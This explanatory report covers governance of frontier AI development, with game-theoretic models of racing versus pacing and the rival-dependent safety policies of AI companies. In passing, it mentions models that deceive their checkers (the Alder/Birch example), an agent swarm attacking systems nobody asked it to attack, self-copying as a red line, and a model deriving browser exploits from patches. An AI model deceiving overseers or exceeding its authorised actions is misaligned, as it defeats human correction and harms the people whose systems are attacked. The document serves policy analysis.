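# Coordinating the Development of Advanced AI: Governance Foundations, a Shared Safety Roadmap and the Case for Competition

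## What are coordinated and uncoordinated AI development?

A handful of companies, most of them American and the rest Chinese, build the most capable AI systems. Development is uncoordinated when each company sets its own speed and safety measures regardless of what the others do. It is coordinated when developers, or the states they work in, adjust what they do on condition that others do the same. A company that delays a product because its own tests went badly may be careful, but it is not coordinating, because the delay doesn't depend on what other developers do.

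Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to get ahead of a rival. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of capability gains so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, stresses that training and technical progress continue under pacing, but companies take the time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

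### The frontier at the end of 2026

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability so far, and a frontier developer is a company or state project that builds such models. Three American companies lead, namely Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On an index of general capability that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, passing the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top. Google's Gemini 4 Argon stood at 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*).

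Chinese developers such as DeepSeek come next, though estimates of how far behind they are vary with the source and the unit of measurement. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because a few points on a test can represent many months of work. Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, is easier to compare. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72% of the compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Chinese companies also favour open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. In October, the best open-weight model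 performed about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

AI systems now do a good part of the work of building AI systems. This is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form a system would design and train its own successor without human help. Nobody has reached that point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI's role in the company's own research and development in the spring of 2026. Its model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic also regularly tests how much faster each new model can make a small training program. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast; the best model in April made it about 52 times as fast. People still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust. To test this kind of judgment, Anthropic used 129 moments when a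 researcher had taken a wrong turn, and its best model proposed a better next step in 64% of them. When the researcher's own step was strong, the models proposed a better one only about a fifth of the time.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks. It examined Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and is 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Readers cannot check the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent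 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noting that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that extrapolation relies on an uncertain curve from a single company. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, however, Hong (2026) reports that six models, including the two leaders, tried tasks from Epoch's daily work and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The acceleration is probably real, but its size and how far it extends beyond well-defined tasks remain open questions.

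### The harms at issue

Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Self-improvement increases this risk because the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, as Anthropic concedes. Amodei sees a small-scale warning in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that far outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

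People can misuse AI to cause harm even when it follows their instructions. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which Epoch's researchers gave an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, the security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model used these fixes to work out how to attack six recent versions of Firefox, without human input and for about $1,000 each. Semafor, summarising an earlier essay by Amodei, mentions the more serious possibility that individuals could use AI to create biological weapons.

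A third fear is conflict between states. President Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A government that believes this has a reason to cut tests short, and perhaps to sabotage a rival that is about to take the lead. A related fear is concentration of power, in which the company or state that controls the strongest systems may gain wealth and influence that nobody else can check. Fortune (2026) lists this among Amodei's long-standing warnings, and Semafor singles out one form of it, autocratic repression.

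These harms do not all have the same remedy. Slowing every frontier developer would give more time to prevent loss of control, but it would do much less about an open-weight model that is already on thousands of computers. Merging all frontier work into one international laboratory might ease the rivalry between states but concentrate more power in one organization than any company holds today.

### The collective action problem

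Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each expect to finish a new model in six months. In testing, both have found that their models sometimes deceive the people who check them, and their safety teams think three more months would probably fix this. Each firm would gladly wait if the other did too, since the order of release would stay the same and both models would be safer. But if Alder waits alone, Birch releases first, takes the customers, and perhaps uses its new model to build the next one sooner. Alder has then lost ground, and an unsafe model has been released anyway. Birch reasons the same way about Alder, so both release on schedule, though each would have preferred that both wait.

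Both firms would prefer that both slow down, but neither can bring this about alone, so they face a collective action problem. If the firms really do have these preferences, a promise is enough, provided that each believes the other. If Birch would rather cheat while Alder waits, Alder also needs evidence that Birch is keeping its promise (game theorists separate the two cases by writing down each side's payoffs). This need for evidence is why the debate puts so much weight on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, and why participants fear a covert project, AI development that a party hides in breach of an agreement.

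Anthropic has publicly described being in Alder's position. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. It says that it could pause alone tomorrow, but that this would mostly change who is in front. It also thinks the temptation to cheat is enormous, because whoever continues while the others wait could take the lead. Governments face the same dilemma. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that the geopolitical benefits of AI may discourage states from regulating it adequately, and that opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness.

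The example assumes that Alder and Birch are equally advanced and that both believe in the danger. A developer with a two-year lead could spend three months on safety and stay ahead. If Birch's managers think their model is safe, the two firms do not share a wish to slow down, and better verification will not change that.

### The ladder of coordination

Coordination covers very different arrangements. It helps to think of a ladder, on which each party gives up more freedom the higher it climbs:

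1. Sharing information. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline on which the United States and China would report AI incidents to each other, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, applauds.
2. Common tests and standards. An international body could write safety standards for advanced AI, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for flying.
3. Joint limits on speed. Every frontier developer could have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next, the period that Amodei proposes for a law, as Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports.
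4. A joint halt. Leading developers in several countries would stop under the same conditions, and each could check that the others had stopped.
5. A single joint project. Rivals would pool their researchers and compute in one laboratory, as European states did for particle physics at CERN.

Lower levels of coordination help make higher ones possible, since parties can hardly limit the speed of progress before they agree on how to measure it. But the levels don't have to be reached in strict order. For example, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* outlines a CERN-like project for safety research only, which could run while companies kept competing to build models.

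Few people object to sharing information about accidents. Most disputes are about how much coordination the danger requires and how much is achievable. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) repeats his conclusion that slowing to 50 is not enough and the driver must stop the car. Amodei calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Calling it infeasible does not answer Häggström, since a stop could be necessary even if nobody can achieve it, but calling it undesirable does. Amodei thinks that people can build AI safely, that authoritarian states must not get there first, and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. The disagreement is therefore over how much time safety work needs, which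 nobody has a good way to measure yet.

Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that a formal agreement between Washington and Beijing "may be near impossible". She thought it would be enough for the two presidents to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries, though that would barely begin coordination.

### Companies and states, promises and law

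A government can hold all the companies in its country to the same rule. Without its help, companies may not be free to agree on much. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can look a lot like a cartel. States have no equivalent authority above them, and they bring their other disputes with them. The United States accuses China of extracting capabilities from American models, and China accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly.

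In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that American companies should pace themselves even if no deal with China is possible. They argue that what matters is how the gap would change if the Americans slowed down. Some of China's capability is homegrown, and some comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. An American slowdown would leave China less to copy, but the gap would still close to the extent that Chinese progress is homegrown.

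The other distinction is between voluntary and binding arrangements. Anthropic has promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable AI. This promise is voluntary, and it is not coordination because it does not depend on what rivals do. Häggström finds it almost absurdly small. Amodei wants a period of 60 to 90 days in law, so the company will accept two weeks alone but two or three months if its competitors have to accept the same. A national law can impose this only on companies within its reach. Covering the rest requires agreements between states, which can themselves be loose declarations or binding treaties. Rivals have agreed to treaties with real verification before, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on missiles, which ended in 2019, but Anthropic observes that the infrastructure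 and trust behind such regimes took decades to build.

### Governance foundations and roadmaps

Governance foundations are the legal powers, auditors, reporting channels and institutions that must exist before limits on AI development can work. If a government announced a 60-day wait tomorrow, officials would need the legal power to demand records and punish a breach, auditors who can read a training log, and a channel through which an engineer could report that the company had started early. Some institution would also have to rule on whether a given model advances the frontier. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies complain that these foundations are missing.

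Some parts of coordinated development already exist. Several governments have an AI safety institute, a body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what an auditor can add. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Publishing such a disagreement is useful, but METR cannot order anyone to act on it, and it worked under an agreement that let Anthropic redact non-public information.

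With governance foundations in place, developers or states could follow a shared safety roadmap, which is an agreed sequence of research, tests, limits and institutions for increasingly capable AI. Unlike a statement of principles, a roadmap commits its signatories to specific actions. It would be hard to prove that a signatory had broken a principle such as "AI must remain under human control". Anthropic says a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Any roadmap can be tested by whether it specifies the same three things for its own measures.

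A roadmap might turn the principle about human control into a red line, a capability or behaviour that the parties agree no AI system may have or show, such as copying itself to outside computers. The roadmap would name the test, and if a model failed, every participating developer would stop training models of that size. Work would resume once a named body accepted the developer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Other parties can notice if one of them breaks any of these provisions. But the provisions are much harder to negotiate than the principle, because every threshold and date burdens some parties more than others.

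## What do formal models say about racing and safety?

Whether Alder and Birch could rely on each other's promises depends on how much each would gain by breaking them. A formal model puts numbers on these gains to find an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can last even if it is bad for everyone, because no player gains by being the first to leave it.

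Suppose waiting together is worth 3 to each firm. Racing together is worth 1 to each, because both release a worse product and neither gets ahead. If one firm races while the other waits, the racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. The middle column of the table shows these payoffs. The right-hand column adds a 50% chance that any race, by one firm or both, ends in a disaster that wipes out both firms, so every expected payoff from a race is halved.

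| Choices | Alder's and Birch's payoffs, no disaster | Alder's and Birch's payoffs, even chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Alder waits, Birch races | 0 and 4 | 0 and 2 |
| Alder races, Birch waits | 4 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both race | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

Without the disaster, a firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, though both firms would do better if both waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) calls the canonical coordination failure. With the disaster, a firm whose rival waits gets 3 by waiting and 2 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a firm that waits alone still gets nothing. This game is a stag hunt. A promise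 to wait that both firms believe is enough to prevent racing in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

In this example, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the probability of disaster reaches one in four, since three quarters of 4 is 3. People who disagree about which game describes AI may therefore disagree only about how likely disaster is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lets readers set their own probability of doom with sliders.

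### Trading safety for speed

Real developers choose how careful to be, which the table leaves out. Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

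Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capability has weight μ in a team's score. Cutting safety can add at most one point to that score, so when μ is large, a weak team can rarely catch up by being reckless.

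Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team could know its budget, for example, but not how hard AI is to build. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing to another team is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is ε × se/μ.
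- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams have no reason to change their safety when gain and loss are equal, which means se/μ = 1/n, or

s = μ/(ne).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams take every precaution once μ reaches ne. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' solution. If all teams were safer than this solution implies, each would gain by reducing its precautions.

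When μ = e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = ½, and the chance of disaster is one half. With four teams, each chooses s = ¼, and the chance rises to three quarters. A team with one chance in four of winning has little to lose by making its own AI less safe, since it will probably never get to use it.

### What rivals know about each other

More information usually makes this race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take more risks. If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore stays back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, which is the highest safety level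 the leader can choose without being overtaken. If the top two teams are equally capable, the leader takes no precautions.

Putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Four teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
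| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public knowledge is less safe than private knowledge when capability matters a lot and the teams are hostile, but safer when capability matters little and hostility is low.

This result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a parameter called decisiveness, which sets how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. A lead of a tenth of a point gives a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and 99% at 50. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a little recklessness then improves the odds of winning by more. It also affects whether openness helps. In the paper's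 plotted case of two hostile states, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, the benefit of a state learning that it is too far behind for racing to be worthwhile outweighs the danger of learning that the race is close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can drive a race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues offer only one case for each combination of gap and information, which is too few to test the model.

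A race can be more dangerous when one side is far behind than when the two are close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology step by step. On each turn a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. If the states are bitter rivals and the one behind has a fair chance of winning with what it already has, it deploys technology it barely understands. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, and the danger falls. If the state behind has little chance of winning or little hostility toward its rival, it waits, and catching up increases the danger. Whether a large American lead over China reduces the risk would then depend on how capable and how desperate the Chinese developers are.

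### When pacing is an equilibrium

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety only once. But companies can watch each other and respond, and the threat of a response can keep a rival from racing ahead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a paper prompted by Amodei's call for pacing, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when such threats would lead profit-seeking firms to slow down without government intervention.

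Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot occur while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster occurs at a rate λ, the hazard, and permanently ends both firms' profits. A hazard of 0.05 a year means a slightly under 5% chance of disaster in any one year above the threshold. In the full model the hazard can grow as capabilities move further above the threshold, but a constant hazard is enough to show the argument.

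A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. When both firms race, each firm's profits therefore grow at α − β. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

A profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate a is worth 1/(r − a) today. Suppose both firms start level at the safety threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed g and never face any danger, so pacing is worth

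P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If they race, profits grow faster but arrive only as long as there has been no disaster, so the hazard works like extra discounting:

R = 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the denominator of P is no larger than that of R. Cancelling r from both sides leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

On the left is the danger the firms avoid by pacing together, and on the right is the growth they give up.

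If r = 0.3, α − β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, with time in years, pacing is worth 1/0.2 = 5 times a year's current profit. Racing is worth 1/0.15 = 6.67 times a year's current profit at a hazard of 0.05, and 1/0.25 = 4 times at a hazard of 0.15. The two are equal at a hazard of 0.1.

That comparison assumes that both firms do the same thing. Whether a firm would slow down alone depends on α and β separately, so let α = 0.4 and β = 0.2. Suppose a firm with a small lead slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing. While the rival is behind, the leader keeps the frontier at the threshold and avoids the hazard. But it gives up (1 − g)α = 0.2 of growth a year, twice the 0.1 it gives up when both slow down, because its rival no longer slows in return. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 0.2. The cutoffs at 0.1 and 0.2 separate the three regions in Fudenberg and Koh's result.

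| Hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (below 0.1) | 5 | 6.67 | Racing |
| 0.15 (between 0.1 and 0.2) | 5 | 4 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.25 (above 0.2) | 5 | 2.86 | Pacing |

In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing, yet racing can persist. If Alder expects Birch to race regardless, Alder avoids 0.15 a year in danger by slowing down but gives up 0.2 in growth. If the firms are level, Alder doesn't avoid even that danger, because Birch alone pushes the frontier over the threshold. To stop racing, both firms would have to change their expectations at once. This is the stag hunt again, and an agreement could do the most good with the least enforcement in this region.

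Coordination is harder in the low-risk region. Firms there prefer racing even to joint restraint, so no amount of trust or verification would make them slow down. Only something that changes the payoffs, such as a law with heavy penalties, would do that. The risk in this region is low only compared with the profits at stake. At a hazard of 0.05, the chance of a disaster within ten years of racing above the threshold is 39%.

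The firms' starting point also matters. If they are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and the danger continues in the meantime. With a hazard of 0.15 in the example, the pause is worthwhile only if it takes less than about a year. If it takes longer, both firms do better to keep racing. An agreement that would have held in one year may therefore no longer hold two years later, even if nobody has become greedier or less afraid.

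### Why hidden models undermine restraint

The racing equilibrium helps sustain the pacing one. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can keep pacing by using a grim trigger, a rule under which both pace until either one races, and then both race forever. The threat is credible because racing is each firm's best response once a race has begun.

But a firm can respond only to what it sees, and companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. In an extension of the model, a rival's progress becomes visible only after a lag of L years. A firm that cheats races unseen for that long and builds a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even after its rival starts racing too. With the same figures and a hazard of 0.15, cheating is worth 4 if the rival notices at once, 4.4 with a lag of one year and 5.4 with a lag of five. Pacing is worth 5, so cheating becomes the better choice at a lag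 of about three years. At a hazard of 0.11, where racing is less dangerous, the limit is only about six months. Firms keep pacing at any lag in the high-risk region and at none in the low-risk region.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from revealing their internal progress, for example to an embedded evaluator. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness is often harmful. The results differ because of what firms can do with the information. If a firm chooses its level of safety once and for all, it can use the knowledge that a rival is close only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. If firms can respond later, seeing each other's progress makes cheating unprofitable. Openness is therefore most likely to help when it comes with an agreement. A government that published every developer's exact capabilities without any agreement on speed could make the race worse.

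### When safety research speeds up a race

Better safety research can support restraint or undermine it, depending on what it improves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms give up less by pacing when the threshold rises faster. If the rate of increase, g, goes from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the hazard above which firms do better by pacing together falls from 0.1 to 0.04. But suppose researchers leave g unchanged and make systems above the threshold less dangerous, cutting the hazard from 0.15 to 0.05. Firms that could have paced with no risk will now race, with a 39% chance of disaster in ten years.

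Stafford and colleagues find the same effect, which they call risk compensation, in their model of two states. In a low-enmity example that tracks the least dangerous equilibrium, neither state deploys the most powerful version available while doing so carries a risk of disaster above about 20%. If research brings that risk just below 20%, the states deploy it when they are level, and below about 17% they deploy it at every stage. At both thresholds, the overall chance of disaster jumps even though the technology has become safer. Further improvements then reduce the danger, because the states' behaviour cannot get more reckless. Bitter rivals already take the greatest risks when the technology is more dangerous, so safety research is more likely to help them.

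Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that risk compensation offsets roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit of more productive safety research in a model of three AI labs. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Safety research still makes the race less dangerous in this model, so risk compensation is a reason to combine safety research with limits on speed rather than to do less of it.

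### More competitors and a bigger prize

Armstrong and colleagues' formula implies that more teams mean less safety when nobody knows anyone's capability. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed.

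When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they go on building it. It doesn't prove that they are sincere, since a firm could say the same things for other reasons.

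The effect of limiting resources also depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are few competitors, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm has enough to pursue both speed and safety. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. Mergers look attractive in this model, but it leaves out the concentration of power they would bring.

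Gan's model addresses how much of the speed of AI development comes from rivalry and how much from impatience. Three labs each decide what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and takes its main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 6%.

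Under a common rule, one more month of delay costs the labs 0.25% of their value because the money arrives a month later, so they accept the delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25%. A lab that decides alone loses the same 0.25%, plus about 2.5% because arriving later worsens its odds of leading the market. It also counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. It therefore accepts the delay only if the hazard falls by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

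The share of the risk attributed to rivalry for the market depends on whether the rivalry is removed before or after each lab has to count all the hazard it causes. Removing the rivalry first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. If labs first have to count all their hazard, the chance falls to 33% with the rivalry still in place, and removing the rivalry closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Neither order is the right one, because the two pressures multiply each other. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the gap to rivalry, or 44% if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

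Even these shares partly follow from the model's assumptions. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and then sets the strength of the rivalry to produce that figure. The calculation shows that impatience and shared danger are too weak to explain a race at that speed, but it doesn't measure how strongly real companies care about arriving first.

In the same calculation, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. If one of three labs slows to the speed of the common rule, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible commitment by one firm slows its rivals. In Gan's model, when there are four labs, rivals slow down in response to a small act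 of restraint only if leading the market is worth more than eight times what a losing lab keeps. If it is worth less, they speed up.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for audits but doesn't limit speed, so the race in the model stays as fast as before. If every lab raised the share of compute it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on speed, it would fall to 4%.

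In Gan's model, development would also slow if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule on their own. Gan concedes that real publication comes late, leaves some research secret and reaches foreign rivals. The model also omits people who would misuse what the labs publish, so it is a poor argument for releasing dangerous capabilities.

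### How much depends on the assumptions

Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms. Stafford and colleagues' results still hold with three or more players, and in most of the other models extra players add danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, more teams make it less likely that a weak and reckless one wins when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. A larger group makes a grim trigger fragile, because a single breach or false alarm sets off a race among all its members. Dasdan proves a related result about trigger arrangements but leaves false alarms as an open problem.

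The fixed rate of safety progress is a more serious weakness. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at speed g whatever the firms do, but safety researchers may need the newest models to study, or money from selling them. Suppose pacing slowed safety progress from 0.5 to 0.2. Pacing would then be worth 1/(0.3 − 0.04) = 3.85 in the worked example, and firms facing a hazard of 0.15 would rather race, which is worth 4. In Gan's model, if safety knowledge didn't grow at all, a delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. The case for pacing therefore depends on using the extra time well. If AI systems came to do much of the safety research, g could instead rise, and firms would give up less by pacing themselves.

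The models also assume that a disaster harms everyone and that everyone agrees on how likely it is. But an attack with a misused model might kill many people and leave the developer's profits intact. If half of all disasters were like that, firms facing a hazard of 0.15 would act as if it were 0.075, which is low enough for them to prefer racing. A firm whose managers believe the danger is half as great would act the same way, and one such firm is enough to prevent pacing. Stafford and colleagues also consider accidents that mainly harm the state that causes them. In that case, states still cut corners to win, but they no longer have a reason to rush to prevent a rival's accident.

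Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profit, and they point out that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about losses to society. Executives and employees would be among the victims of a catastrophe, which gives them another reason to pace. But other motives push towards racing. A government that sees a rival's victory as a disaster in itself has an enmity close to 1, and high enmity lowers safety in the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their colleagues. Less enmity never makes the race more dangerous in these models, whereas openness, a narrower gap and better safety technology can each help or harm.

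Rivals can also bargain over their enmity. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leader that shares other technical discoveries with a laggard if the laggard agrees to stay out of one dangerous line of development. Under some conditions, both sides keep the bargain without outside enforcement because each is better off than it would be in a race.

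## Has competition made AI companies less careful?

In the race models, developers cut safety when it helps them win. It is harder to tell whether real companies do the same, because they seldom publish their reasons for a decision. The documented evidence consists of companies' written statements that a rival's conduct can change their own precautions. The rest is inferred from timing and cost or alleged by critics and the press.

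### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The leading developers have each published a policy that ties safeguards to capabilities. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". But OpenAI may adjust these requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

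Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. The duty to stay stricter than the rival limits the damage, because OpenAI could never become the least careful developer by using the clause. The test of overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous model is on sale, a second may add little danger, and each company in turn can judge its own contribution to be small. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to affect its safeguards, but not that OpenAI has ever loosened them for that reason.

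Anthropic has gone further. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out stricter safety levels for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's acknowledgment that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry.

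Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to the collective action problem, since a developer that paused alone would let those with the weakest protections set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened, and it gave up the promise because it expected pressure from rivals, before any of them had forced it to.

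The remaining promises depend on what competitors do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models. Roughly, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace the company's whole research staff or if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
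| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed the rivals' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, the situation that matters most in a race. Anthropic's old policy would have required it to pause even then. Anthropic now says it would strongly consider pausing in that situation, and it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

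According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to ease its safety restrictions reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

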